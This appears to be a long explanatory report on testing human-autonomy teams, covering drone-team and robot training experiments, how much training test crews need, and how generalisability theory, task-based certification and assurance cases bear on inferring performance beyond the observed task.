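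The software's score depended heavily on its partners. In 120 earlier test runs with simple software agents in the other two roles, it averaged 889, better than the average volunteer. With people, it averaged 608, even though Cooke and colleagues had given them a template for writing messages because the software could not understand everything they might type. Some of the score in the "machine" column of IDA's framework may therefore be due to the people or programs working with the machine.

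The comparison of mission scores makes the software look slightly better than it was. In four of its 50 missions, technical faults stopped the software pilot from interacting with its teammates at all. The researchers treated those scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. That is reasonable in a study of how people coordinate with a working machine, but an operational tester would have to count those faults as failures.

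Teams with the experimenter did best on every measure in the table and were the only ones whose mission scores improved significantly over the session. Their odds of overcoming a roadblock were about four times those of the volunteers' teams. Cooke and colleagues conclude that a teammate who offers and requests information at the right time can improve the whole team's performance.

The experiment is good evidence that changing the pilot changed the result, because the researchers assigned each team's pilot. It is weaker evidence that communication was responsible, since the experimenter also knew the task far better than the volunteers. To separate the effect of communication from that of task knowledge, the same experimenter could fly with the script in half the teams and without it in the rest.

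The ratings of teamwork have a similar problem. In the 20-team experiment, teams with higher ratings had significantly higher mission scores (*p* = 0.002). But the observers gave each rating after the team had photographed the target, when they could already know how well it had gone. They also based it partly on whether members communicated in time, and lateness directly reduces the number of targets a team can photograph. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if the ratings measured nothing beyond what the score measures.

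Software pilots produced more stable coordination than human pilots did, but Cooke reports that teams performed best when their coordination was somewhere between very rigid and very loose. This resembles the curve that Wojton and colleagues describe for intervention. If a rescue programme rewarded its team for following the same sequence every time, the team could handle routine casualties smoothly but adapt badly when a stairwell collapses.

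### Trust and workload as causes or results

Researchers often treat trust as a cause of good performance. In *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Cohen, Demir and colleagues describe it as a proven key factor in how well human-autonomy teams perform. Cooke's later drone study, which included planned failures, shows why it is hard to tell whether trust improves performance or good performance builds trust.

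The researchers sorted the teams into high, average and low performers by their scores and the number of failures they overcame. Members of low-performing teams trusted the supposed software pilot less than members of other teams. Distrust may have made them perform badly, but the poor results may also have reduced their trust, because they completed the trust questionnaires at the end of each session, after they had seen the pilot fail and had struggled to recover. Trust also fell over time in all three groups, including the high performers.

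Low and average performers trusted their human teammates less, too. This fits the second explanation fairly well, since a team that is doing badly may blame everyone in it. It also fits a third possible explanation, that some people are less trusting in general and work less well in teams.

Workload had an even less straightforward relationship with success, since both the best and the worst teams reported a higher workload than the average ones. The best teams may have been busy coordinating and the worst busy recovering from mistakes, but the questionnaire can't distinguish these two kinds of work. An evaluator who assumed a lower workload was better would have preferred the average teams to the best ones.

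Testers can get better evidence by changing one feature of the teamwork and keeping the machine's other abilities the same. They could have the robot announce its arrival time in a randomly chosen half of the rescues and stay silent in the rest. If teams treated more casualties when the robot spoke, the announcements would be the likely cause. Researchers can also train the people on the team to communicate differently.

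Even a well-designed experiment of this kind may not isolate a single factor. The robot's announcements could improve the medic's awareness, increase her trust and add to her workload at once. The programme would learn that announcements help, which is enough to decide whether to install them. To design a different robot, it would need to know why they help, and that would take further tests.

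## How much training a team should have before the test

A team's score depends partly on how much practice its members have had. In Cooke and colleagues' experiment with 20 drone teams, average scores rose by more than half over five missions. Scoring only the first mission would have made the teams look much weaker than scoring only the fifth.

If a team has had too little practice, the test mostly measures early confusion. A medic who has never seen the robot may spend ten minutes working out how to stop it, so her first rescue is a poor guide to what she could do with it after a week. Too much practice on the test scenario inflates the team's score. If she has rehearsed in the same building a dozen times, she knows that the worst casualty is under the stairs and goes there without waiting for the drone. Her team scores well, even though she may have learned little about working with the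 machines.

### What the test rules require

*DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the US military's general rule for operational testing, requires testers to evaluate a system "with trained operators" in realistic conditions. It does not specify how many hours of training the operators need or what standard they must reach.

The purpose of operational testing suggests that test crews should have about as much training as ordinary crews will get. According to AcqNotes' *Evaluation of Operational Effectiveness*, testers have to take account of the organisation, training and tactics of the "representative personnel" who use the system. DoD (2023) summarised earlier rules for cybersecurity tests, which listed training and support documents as possible parts of a representative test environment, along with the hardware, the software and the help desk. On this view, a rescue programme tests its training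 course together with its robot.

The standard is hard to apply to a new kind of machine, because nobody yet knows what ordinary training will be. With few experienced operators to teach them, the first test crews may have to learn from the engineers who built the machine. Those crews would know its quirks better than later crews, who will learn from an instructor and a manual. If an engineer stands beside the medic and answers her questions, the testers also learn nothing about the written instructions they have to evaluate.

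### People who will have no training

Some people will meet the machine without any preparation. The rescue robot will reach casualties who have never seen one, and neighbours will try to help it move the rubble. If testers used trained volunteers in these roles, the test would not show how the robot works with the untrained people it will usually meet.

The same applies to products for the public. Bean and colleagues could have taught their participants which symptoms to mention before they consulted a language model. That might have raised the scores, but the participants would have been better prepared than the people who use chatbots. Research on training offers little help here. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that studies of coordination and training do not fully address how non-experts adapt.

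Tests with untrained people can also reveal design faults that training would hide. If most casualties grab the robot's arm when it approaches, the programme can redesign the arm or have the robot speak first. A trained volunteer would keep her hands down, so the testers would miss the problem.

Tests with untrained people need many participants, because a volunteer who has been through one rescue knows what the robot does next. Running 20 rescues therefore takes 20 sets of new volunteers. A programme can recruit fewer by using untrained people only in the roles that untrained people will fill in real use. In a full rescue, for example, the medic could have completed her course, while the people playing casualties have had no briefing about the robot.

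There is a weaker case for testing untrained medics as well. Their results would show what happens when a replacement who hasn't taken the course arrives mid-disaster, but not what the team can normally do.

### Three kinds of training for 30 drone teams

The content of the training can matter even when its length stays the same. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, compared three kinds of training in the drone simulation that Cooke's group uses. (The lead author is Craig Johnson of Arizona State University, not the Johnson of the Blocks World experiment.)

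Sixty people served as navigators and photographers on 30 teams. The supposed software pilot was an experimenter who followed a script, as in the earlier study with planned failures. Every team had a half-hour slideshow and a 40-minute practice mission, then flew five scored 40-minute missions. Ten teams received each kind of training.

| Training | What the slides added | What happened in the practice mission |
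|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing beyond the controls, roles and basic procedure | The pilot waited 60 seconds before sending or requesting essential information |
| Coordination | What information each teammate could see, and encouragement to share it | The pilot waited only 20 seconds |
| Trust calibration | A warning that the pilot was still in development, made mistakes and needed persistence | The pilot was slow to respond, and a researcher told participants to send the message again |

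The first scored mission had no planned failures, and each of the other four had two. A team overcame a failure only if it solved the problem and took a good photograph within a time limit, usually seven minutes. Four of the failures were in the equipment. In one of these, the photographer could no longer message the pilot and had to go through the navigator. In three others, the pilot malfunctioned, for instance by repeatedly asking for information it already had. The researchers left the eighth failure, which combined the two kinds, out of the analysis.

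They had chosen the training after studying the best and worst teams in an earlier experiment. Teams had overcome equipment failures by sharing information quickly and the pilot's failures by persisting with it. The researchers therefore expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and trust calibration to help with the pilot's failures, but both predictions were wrong.

| Measure | Coordination training | Trust-calibration training |
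|---|---|---|
| Equipment failures overcome | No better than control | No better than control |
| Pilot's failures overcome | More than control (*p* = 0.024) | No better than control |
| Efficiency at each target | Higher than control (*p* = 0.007) | No significant difference from control |
| Information offered for each request | More than control (*p* = 0.030) | No significant difference from control |
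| "I trusted the pilot", after the last mission | No significant difference from control | Higher than control (*p* = 0.002) |
| Longer questionnaire about trust in the pilot | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Coordination training improved the teams' routine work and helped them when the pilot failed. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the training did not help with equipment failures because those required unusual solutions, such as sending a message through someone who would not normally pass it on. The training had made teams faster at sending messages in one sequence but had given them no practice in changing that sequence.

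Trust calibration training changed what people reported about the pilot but not how well they coped with its mistakes. Teams with this training trusted the pilot about as much after the last mission as after the first. Johnson and colleagues take this as a sign that the warning had prepared people for failures. But steady trust may not have been well calibrated, since the pilot had failed several times between the two questionnaires and a well-informed partner might have come to trust it less. Participants also had little use for better judgement about when to rely on the pilot, because nobody else could steer the aircraft.

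The experiment helps to separate the effect of good communication from that of skill at the task, which the study of the software pilot could not do. Every team had a scripted experimenter as its pilot, and the special behaviour ended with the practice mission, so a more expert pilot cannot easily explain why the coordination teams did better afterwards. The slides also differed, so the pilot's example may not explain the whole difference.

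The results need repeating before a programme relies on them. The benefit for the pilot's failures differed from the one the researchers had predicted, and each group faced at most 30 of those failures. The efficiency result is weaker than its *p*-value suggests. Its test had 934 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent observations available to estimate chance variation), which implies that the researchers treated each target as a separate observation. But they assigned training to teams, and targets photographed by the same team are likely to have similar scores. Johnson and colleagues also recorded overall mission scores, but their paper concentrates on narrower measures and does not establish that either kind of training improved the overall scores.

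All 30 teams had 70 minutes of preparation, so the experiment cannot show how much training is enough. It does show that a description of the training needs to include its content as well as its length. Two testers who each trained teams for 70 minutes, but with different slides and practice missions, could have disagreed about how well teams recover from this pilot's mistakes.

### When practice changes the machine

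The scripted pilot learned nothing from its teammates. When a machine does learn, training before the test changes both members of the team.

In *cross-training*, teammates swap roles so that each understands the other's job. *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) adapted the method for a person and an industrial robot. The person placed screws in three positions, and the robot drilled them. Some people preferred to place all the screws first, while others wanted the robot to drill each one before they placed the next. The researchers asked each of the 36 participants which order they preferred, then deliberately started the robot with a different plan.

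One group cross-trained by swapping roles with a virtual robot in a virtual workshop. When the participant placed screws, the robot updated its estimate of what she would do next. When she drilled, it learned how she wanted the drilling done. In the other group, participants always placed the screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad, a common way to teach a robot. Everyone then did the job with a real robot that used what the virtual one had learned.

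After cross-training, 96% of the robot's planned actions matched what the participant wanted, compared with 75% after training by ratings. The researchers measured how smoothly the robot worked with the 20 participants who preferred to place one screw while it drilled another.

| Average time during the task | Cross-training | Training by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Person and robot both moving | 5.44 seconds | 3.18 seconds |
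| Person waiting | 7.19 seconds | 10.17 seconds |
| Robot waiting | 4.61 seconds | 9.22 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant. After cross-training, the person and robot spent 71% more time moving simultaneously. Nikolaidis and Shah also report that people spent 41% less time waiting, but their averages show that the cross-trained group waited 29% less than the other group, and the other group waited 41% longer than the cross-trained group.

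Participants who had cross-trained also trusted the robot more. When rating on a five-point scale how much they agreed that they trusted it to do the right thing at the right time, they averaged 3.84, compared with 2.82 in the other group.

These results favor cross-training, but they do not show how much better a trained team is than an untrained one, because everyone trained. The researchers did not compare how long the two groups took to finish the job. They also could not measure training time reliably, because participants often stopped to talk to the experimenters. Cross-training seemed to take slightly longer, and the extra time may explain some of its advantage.

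The robot also adapted to each participant, so its behaviour at the end of training differed from one participant to the next. Nikolaidis and Shah point out that a robot that follows one person's preferences is unlikely to be a good partner for somebody else. If a rescue robot trains with one medic for a month and is tested with her, the score applies to that pair. A programme that plans to move robots between medics should test them with new partners, or reset them first.

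### Practising variations

Repeating one task is the most common way to train a team. It produces good results on that task but prepares people poorly for surprises. In *perturbation training*, the trainer disturbs the task during practice so that the team has to find new ways to coordinate. Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen (2010) developed the method with all-human drone teams in *Training Adaptive Teams* and proposed that teams could apply the experience to new situations.

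In *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams*, Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah (2017) tried this training with teams of one person and a simulated robot. Each team had to put out fires in a row of five houses, and at each step they had ten seconds to agree on which fires to fight. Wind spread the fires, and dryness made houses burn down sooner.

The researchers randomly assigned 36 people to one of three conditions, and every team had six training rounds:

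- Teams in the repetition group practised six times without wind or dryness.
- Teams in the first variation group practised twice in those conditions, twice with wind and twice with dryness. Their robot used AdaPT, a learning method that stores a strategy for each variation and draws on all of them in a new situation.
- Teams in the second variation group had the same varied practice, but their robot used ordinary trial-and-error learning (Q-learning) and kept a single strategy, which it revised as it went along. The robot in the repetition group also learned this way.

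All the teams then faced three new fires. One had no wind or dryness, and the other two combined wind and dryness in ways nobody had practised.

| Test | AdaPT with varied practice, against repetition |
|---|---|
| No wind or dryness | No significant difference |
| Light wind, severe dryness | Better (*p* = 0.0045) |
| Strong wind, slight dryness | Better on average, but not significantly |

Varied practice with AdaPT did not measurably reduce the teams' performance on the basic task, and it clearly improved performance on one of the two new tasks. That improvement remains statistically significant after correcting for three tests. Participants in the AdaPT group also agreed more strongly that their team had adapted well.

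It is less clear that varied practice was responsible, because the AdaPT group also had a different robot. Comparing the second variation group with the repetition group could have separated the two explanations, since their robots used the same kind of learning. But Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported only how each of those groups compared with the AdaPT group. With the same varied practice, AdaPT teams beat the Q-learning teams on the basic task (*p* = 0.0037) and on the test with strong wind, where the difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.0491). The researchers conclude that people could not make up for a robot that learned poorly, even with varied practice.

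The robot also had far more practice than its partner. Besides some basic training before the experiment, it ran 200,000 simulated iterations before each of the six training rounds, or 1.2 million in total. Describing the team as having had "six practice rounds" would therefore be accurate only for the human.

Another 12 people trained in the simulation with AdaPT and then took the tests with a physical robot. On average they did slightly better than the people who stayed in the simulation, though the difference could have been due to chance. This is encouraging for programmes that can offer little practice with real machines. However, an experimenter corrected the robot's speech-recognition errors by hand, whereas a working team would have had to deal with them itself.

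### Reviewing a mission afterwards

Few recent trials have tested how to train people to work with machines. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool based on the after-action review, in which a team discusses a completed mission to find out what to do better. Ordinary reviews suit human teams because members can explain what they were trying to do. A robot's intentions are harder to reconstruct, so the tool gave people a visual replay of a simulated search mission. Teams that used it did not perform significantly better than the others.

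One null result is reason to test a training method before assuming it works, though it does not show that reviews are useless. Experiments on AI advice offer little guidance because few gave participants even simple feedback.

Anania, a research psychologist at a US Navy training centre, and her co-authors suggest using synthetic crew members to train people who will work with uncrewed aircraft. The coordination training in the drone experiment is modest evidence for this, since one practice mission with a prompt and informative pilot appeared to improve how the whole team communicated. But training with a synthetic crew member that behaves better than the real one could lead people to expect too much.

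### A rehearsed scenario and a new one

A test can separate general skill from familiarity with the scenario. For example, some rescue crews could train for a week in one collapsed building while others receive only basic safety instructions. Testers would then score both groups in that building and in one that neither group has seen.

| | Rehearsed building | New building |
|---|---|---|
| Trained crews | 80 | 62 |
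| Untrained crews | 60 | 58 |
| Gain from training | 20 | 4 |

If the testers used only the rehearsed building, they would report that training adds 20 points, but in the new building it adds 4. The other 16 points seem to come from knowing details of the first building, such as where the floor is weak and which way the robot will turn at the stairs. The untrained crews' scores show that the new building is only about two points harder. Without those scores, the trained crews' fall from 80 to 62 could mean that the new building was much harder.

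The right score to report depends on how people will use the system. Rescue crews seldom work in the same building twice, so 62 is a better estimate of what trained crews will achieve. A factory worker who places screws for the same robot every day repeats the rehearsed task on the job, so a score on that task would be fair to report.

Even the gain of four points is uncertain. Suppose there are ten crews in each group and their scores typically differ from the group's average by 10 points. The standard error of the difference between two groups is then:

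10 × √(2/10) ≈ 4.5 points

The 20-point gain is more than four times the error, but the 4-point gain is smaller than the error. The testers would need about 98 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point gain. The drone experiment had ten teams in each group, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been too small to detect some effects. A finding that training made "no significant difference" in a new scenario is therefore weak evidence that training had no effect there.

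The gain might also be small because dust in the new building blinds the drone, so that no crew could score much above 60. The testers could check this by training a third group in the new building. If those crews scored about 80, better teamwork or local knowledge could have raised the other crews' scores, and the week in the first building had not provided what they needed. If the third group scored 63, the testers would need a different building to find out how much the week of training helped.

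Testers also have to control the order of the runs, because an untrained crew that starts in the rehearsed building has had some practice by the time it reaches the new one. They could start half the crews in each building or use separate crews for each.

### When exercises count as tests

Military practice is moving towards less separation between training and testing. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, recommended that testing flow seamlessly into training and operations. DoD Instruction 5000.98 already requires testers to use training and exercises as much as they can, although they must still run their own tests for anything those events do not cover.

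Exercises provide many more hours of use than a formal test could, and they involve the people who will operate the system. Testers could also follow a crew from its first day and draw a learning curve, which would be more informative than one score. Suppose teams with one robot score 55 in their first rescue and 70 in their tenth, while teams with a second robot score 62 and 66. The first robot would suit a full-time crew, and the second would suit volunteers who use it once a year.

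A crew might rehearse the same scenario that is later used to test it. A Department of Defense manual has a strict rule against the equivalent problem in AI models. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the training data and includes both familiar and new kinds of example, and they must not show it to the developers. But the rule does not cover the scenarios that crews rehearse. The manual also expects developers, testers and the people who train users to share simulation environments, which makes it easy for a crew to encounter the test scenario in advance.

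A programme could extend the rule to crews by having the testers write several scenarios and keep them from both the instructors and the developers. The crews would know what kind of emergency to expect, but not the building, the number of casualties or when the radio will fail. This would cost little compared with the test itself. But the scenarios would lose their value after use, because crews talk to one another.

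### What a test report should state

The Department requires test plans to specify when, how and how often a system's AI models learn, including whether they learn during the test. A report on a human-autonomy team should give the same information about the people. For the rescue team, it should state:

- who the medics were, and what experience they had with this robot or similar machines
- how many hours they trained, who taught them, and whether ordinary crews will get the same course
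- what the training covered, including any failures they practised and how the robot behaved during practice
- how much the machines practised, with which partners, and whether they kept learning during the test
- which scenarios the crews had rehearsed, and how long before the test they last trained
- the scores on rehearsed and new scenarios separately, in the order in which each crew did them
- the scores of a less-trained group on the same scenarios, if the report claims that training helped.

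Most details of a team's training are easy to record at the time and very hard to reconstruct later. The record also lets officials notice when a result is out of date. If the medics in the test had a five-day course and the programme later cuts it to two days, the robot will be the same, but the old score will no longer apply to the medics who use it.

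## What can be inferred from one observed task

A rescue team that does well in a collapsed building may have to work in a flooded street next. Before sending it there, officials have to decide how much they can infer from its work in the building about how it will do in the street.

Wojton and colleagues think testers can infer a lot from one observed task if they measure the teamwork as well as the outcome. They claim in their briefing that their framework shows whether a team is "effective in general, not just effective during the observed task." The Department of Defense recommends a more cautious approach in its 2025 guidebook, *task-based certification*, in which testers approve an autonomous system for limited operations with specific tasks, then approve more tasks as the system matures.

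### Approval one task at a time

The Department models this method on human training, in which people earn qualifications in stages. Testers break a mission into smaller tasks, decide how to measure performance on each one, and test the system in realistic scenarios. They approve the system only for tasks on which it has proved trustworthy enough. A rescue robot might first be certified to carry casualties over level ground, then certified for stairs a year later.

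The method can cover teams as well as machines, because the Department wants testers to assess how people and the system perform a task together. The Department expects these assessments to help people decide how much to trust the system with a given task. For example, a medic who knows that the robot is not certified for stairs has good reason to carry the casualty down herself.

Task-based certification also generalises from a few runs to many others, though much less far than IDA's claim does. The testers may have tried the robot on six staircases, and the next one may have broken steps or a tighter turn. A certificate limited to dry concrete stairs at least a metre wide would be a safer prediction, but the medic could seldom use it.

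### The premises behind IDA's claim

To conclude from one task that a team is effective in general, a tester needs four premises:

1. The measures are valid, so a team that scores well for awareness really is aware.
2. The features they measure cause good performance and do not merely accompany it.
3. Those features also cause good performance on other tasks.
4. The team will still have those features on other tasks.

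Suppose the medic always knows where the robot is during the building rescue, and the testers rate the team highly for awareness. She may know because she can hear the robot's motor. In a flood, the noise of the water could keep her from hearing it. Awareness might matter just as much there, but she would have less of it, so the fourth premise would fail even if the other three held.

Wojton and colleagues offer some support for the first two premises, because they took all their measures from earlier scientific research. But they report no test in which these measures predicted a team's results. They also acknowledge that existing experience is with human teams and people using tools, which differ from human-machine teams. The drone experiments give mixed support for the second premise, since teams with new partners interacted better after a break but performed worse.

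The briefing assumes the other two premises. Its definition of a team's capability gives reason to doubt them, because it refers to a particular environment and the specific missions the team must perform. One measure is how well the members' knowledge of the mission fits together, and a team could know a great deal about building rescues and almost nothing about floods. Wojton and colleagues also list methods for "multiple tasks or missions" among their next research steps, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the framework already shows general effectiveness.

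A weaker claim is easier to defend. A tester who has measured how a team works can often explain its score, and that explanation is a better basis for predicting the next result than the score alone. This would justify recording the team's interactions, but not approving the team for floods.

### Sampling tasks as well as crews

Testers can also generalise from a sample of tasks without explaining why the team succeeded, much as a pollster generalises from a sample of voters. *Generalisability theory* is a statistical method from psychological and educational testing for judging how far such a sample supports a wider claim. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam said it concerns how adequately people can infer a "universe" score from a set of observations. The universe contains every condition the tester would accept in place of those tested, and the universe score is the average score across the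 whole universe.

The tester has to decide what belongs in the universe. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025), a teaching module first published in 1992, gives the example of measuring writing ability. One investigator might accept any college instructor with a doctorate in English as a rater, while another might care only about the judgement of high school teachers. Similarly, one rescue programme might want to know how its team performs in collapsed buildings, while another might also include floods and train crashes.

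Suppose testers choose crews and tasks at random and have every crew do every task once, which statisticians call a fully crossed design. They score all the tasks on the same scale and average the results. If they repeated the whole test with new crews and new tasks, the average would come out differently. Brennan's rule for calculating how much it would vary is to divide each source of variance by the number of conditions in the average:

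variance of the average = crew variance / crews + task variance / tasks + residual variance / runs

Crew variance reflects how much crews differ in ability, and task variance reflects how much tasks differ in difficulty. The residual covers everything else, including chance and the tendency of a crew to do unusually well or badly on a particular task. Suppose the crew, task and residual variances are 4, 8 and 12, and the programme can do thirty runs.

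| Design | Crew part | Task part | Residual part | Variance of the average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 crews, 1 task | 0.13 | 8.00 | 0.40 | 8.53 | 2.9 |
| 6 crews, 5 tasks | 0.67 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 2.67 | 1.6 |
| 3 crews, 10 tasks | 1.33 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.53 | 1.6 |
| 1 crew, 30 tasks | 4.00 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 4.67 | 2.2 |

Testing six crews on five tasks takes the same number of runs as testing thirty crews on one task, but gives less than a third of the variance. Adding crews cannot make up for testing only one task, because the task's contribution to the variance stays at 8 however many crews take part.

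With the single-task design, the testers would also underestimate their uncertainty. Their thirty scores would vary only because of crew differences and the residual, so they would calculate a standard error of √(16/30), or about 0.73 points. The real uncertainty about performance across tasks is four times as large. The testers could not discover this from their data, because one task gives no information about how much tasks differ.

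Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe a similar mistake with exams. An investigator wants to know whether candidates would rank in the same order if they answered different questions on a different day, but reports a statistic from a single sitting. That statistic leaves out variation between days, so it probably makes the exam look more reliable than it is.

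The smaller standard error, 0.73, is correct for a certificate that covers only the observed task. The Council of Europe explains that an investigator treats test items as *fixed* when she is interested in those particular items, and as *random* when she regards them as a sample from a much larger collection. Task-based certification treats the task as fixed. IDA's claim treats it as random, so the correct standard error is 2.9. The same thirty rescues could therefore strongly support a certificate but only weakly support a claim of general effectiveness.

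These variances are invented, but tasks can matter this much in practice. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* analyses real scores from people who did several tasks in front of several raters. The variance between people was 0.298, while the variance from different people doing well on different tasks was 0.493. Ten tasks with one rater each gave more consistent scores than five tasks with three raters each (0.82 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect), even though the first design needed ten ratings per person and the second fifteen. Human-autonomy teams may vary more or less from task to task than these people did, and a programme has to run several tasks to find out.

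Comparing two machines on one task avoids part of the problem. If two robots work in the same building with the same crews, the building's difficulty affects both scores and cancels out of the difference between them. But one robot may happen to suit that building better than the other. In Brennan's data, differences in the overall difficulty of tasks had a variance of 0.092, compared with 0.493 for people's uneven performance across tasks. If machines are similarly uneven, a ranking from one building could easily reverse in another.

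Adding a second scenario can lower the variance without raising the total cost. Each new scenario needs a site, props and a scoring plan. Suppose these cost as much as ten runs. Thirty runs of one scenario then cost the same as twenty runs divided between two. If ten crews each do both scenarios, the variance is 0.4 + 4 + 0.6 = 5.0, much lower than the 8.53 for thirty runs of one scenario.

### When the future task is a new kind of task

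The calculation depends on random sampling. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), from NCME, a US association of testing specialists, bases its simplest crossed design on a random sample of people and an independent random sample of test items. Military testers can come close to sampling crews at random, but sampling tasks this way is harder because nobody has a complete list of the tasks a team will do over the next twenty years.

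The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed to destroy static targets such as buildings. When operators later needed to hit moving vehicles, they used the same bomb and worked out new techniques for it. Testing the bomb against fifty randomly chosen buildings could have given a precise estimate of its accuracy against buildings, and testing it against a thousand would have made that estimate more precise, but neither test would have shown whether it could hit a moving vehicle.

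Suppose six rescue crews average 70 points on five building rescues, with a standard error of 1.6. The testers might reasonably expect an average between about 67 and 73 across buildings of that kind. If floods lower the crews' performance by 15 points, their true average in floods is far outside that range, and the testers could not have learned this from the calculation.

The Department expects people to find new uses for autonomous systems too. They might need to fly a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS in a war where the enemy blocks the signal, or send a ground vehicle designed for US roads to the United Kingdom, where traffic drives on the left. The Department thinks testers will have to prove that such adaptations work, because these systems will not always have a human operator to make them work. A human-autonomy team can adapt more easily because its human members can invent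 new techniques, as the bomb's operators did. But the medic's new technique may require something the robot cannot do.

Officials can also be too cautious. The Department warns that commanders may use a system in situations where it will fail, or leave it behind when it would have helped. A strict list of certified tasks protects against the first mistake but makes the second more likely. If approving a capable robot for floods takes a year, people it could have rescued may drown in the meantime.

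### Predicting from an explanation

For a new kind of task, a tester has to rely on some understanding of why the team succeeds. Porter, Wojton and colleagues wrote, "Valid generalization is not possible without a model." This claim is too strong for tasks that resemble a random sample, because the sampling itself justifies the inference. It is much more convincing when a bomb is used against a moving target for the first time.

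Porter and colleagues compare testing machines that make decisions with testing aircraft. Engineers understand aerodynamics well enough to test an aircraft near the limits of its intended range and infer that it is safe within them, and the same theory applies to the next aircraft. No comparable theory covers machines that make decisions, since two of them may use entirely different information to reach the same choice.

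They illustrate the danger with an autonomous car. A car trained and tested where the ground rises at the edge of the road, as it often does at a kerb or bank, may learn to detect the rise rather than the edge. It would seem to detect the edge perfectly until it came to a cliff, where the ground drops, and then it would drive off. Testing it on more roads with kerbs would not reveal the fault. The medic who listens for the robot's motor presents the same problem, because the testers see good awareness but mistake its cause.

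To find such errors, Porter and colleagues advise testers to look for any behaviour they failed to predict, not only bad behaviour. A surprisingly good result also means that the testers have misunderstood something, while commanders can plan around a known weakness. Before a flood exercise, testers could write down how they expect the team to perform and why. If they predict that the medic will keep track of the robot and she does not, they should also doubt their explanation of the building result.

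A very high score on the observed task can be a reason for caution. Porter and colleagues warn that developers may optimise a machine so closely for one task that it adapts badly to related ones. They want testers to measure flexibility as well as performance. A robot that scores 76 in the building could be a better purchase than one that scores 80 for a programme that also expects floods.

They also propose extending approval gradually, much as hospital doctors are trained, when a system is too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. The programme approves the least risky ability first and lets people use it under supervision. Meanwhile, the machine records what it would have done with abilities it may not yet use, and testers study those records before approving more.

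Recording what a robot would have done in real situations would suit task-based certification, because nobody has to stage them. For a team, however, the records cover only the machine's side. The robot might record that it would have carried a casualty down a staircase, but the testers would not learn whether the medic would have let it, or whether she would have been in its path.

### Assurance cases

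Testers who rely on several kinds of evidence need a way to combine them. The Department of Defense recommends an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is safe and fit for its purpose. Its writers start with one broad claim, break it into narrower claims, and attach evidence to each. They also list *defeaters*, reasons a claim might be wrong, and answer them where they can.

For the rescue team, the broad claim might be that it can rescue people from collapsed buildings of up to three storeys. Part of the case could look like this:

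| Narrower claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The drone finds survivors in rubble | 2,000 flights over hidden dummies | All the rubble was concrete, and many houses are timber |
| Medics respond correctly to the drone's alerts | Thirty full rescues by six crews | No rescue lasted more than two hours |
| The team performs as well in buildings it has not seen | Similar scores in five buildings | All five stood on the same test range |

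The last claim is a modest version of IDA's. In an ordinary test report it might go unstated, but here somebody has to write it down, so a critic can ask why five buildings on one range are enough.

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a workshop series that Cooke helped to organise, concludes that assurance depends on context and cannot be established permanently. An assurance argument holds only for the environment, assumptions and types of fault its writers considered. The report recommends stating what the argument does not guarantee and how sensitive it is to changes in context. For the rescue team, the case should state that it does not cover floods.

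Writing an assurance case takes a lot of time, and the Department acknowledges that overall confidence is hard to judge when many parts are uncertain. Suppose the broad claim depends on ten narrower ones, each well supported, with a 95% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is only about 60%. An assurance case also adds no evidence. Skilled writers could produce a convincing one from a single rescue in one building, so reviewers still have to ask how many tasks and crews the testers used.

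### What to retest after a change

An assurance case is most useful when something changes, because it links each claim to its evidence. If engineers replace part of the robot, testers can find the claims that depend on that part and repeat only the tests that support them.

The Department suggests a related method for software, called *code isolation*. Engineers keep safety-critical code, such as flight control, separate from the rest. Testers then examine changes to the critical code thoroughly and changes to other code more lightly, which saves time.

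In a team, changing seemingly minor code can have serious effects. Suppose an update changes the drone's alert from "survivor found" to "possible survivor". Engineers might class the update as minor because it doesn't affect the flight controls or the image-recognition software, but medics who trusted the old message may start to ignore the new one. Anyone deciding what to retest therefore has to consider how the change affects the people as well as the machine.

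| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New wording for the drone's alerts | How medics respond, in a few full rescues |
| New image-recognition software | The drone alone, then full rescues, because its errors may now occur in places where medics do not expect them |
| Stronger motor in the robot's arm | The robot alone, then full rescues if it moves noticeably faster or more loudly |
| Shorter training course for medics | Full rescues with medics from the new course |
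| First use in floods | Every claim that relied on evidence from buildings |

To check an update, testers can have the same crews use the old and new versions on the same tasks, with half the crews starting on each version. Differences in difficulty between tasks then cancel out, so the testers need fewer runs than they did for the original estimate. They should still use more than one task, since an update that helps in open rubble may cause trouble on stairs.

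Machines that keep learning can change without a software update. The Department gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches, learns to avoid brown surfaces, and may then behave differently on other brown terrain. Such a machine can also lose its training for rare but important situations. Retesting only after each software release would miss these changes, so the programme would have to repeat a fixed set of tests that includes the rare situations at regular intervals.

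Changing the crew requires less retesting if the original test used several crews. In the earlier example, crew variance was 4, so crews' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the overall average is 70 and the pass mark is 60, almost any crew from the same source will pass, and the programme can replace a crew without a new test. If the pass mark is 67, about one crew in fifteen would fall below it, so a short check of each new crew would be worthwhile. Testing a single crew thirty times would not allow this calculation, because it would not show how much crews differ.

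The calculation applies only to crews like those tested. If volunteers replace professional medics, the variance measured between the earlier crews may no longer be relevant, just as tests on buildings were not relevant to using the GBU-12 against moving targets.

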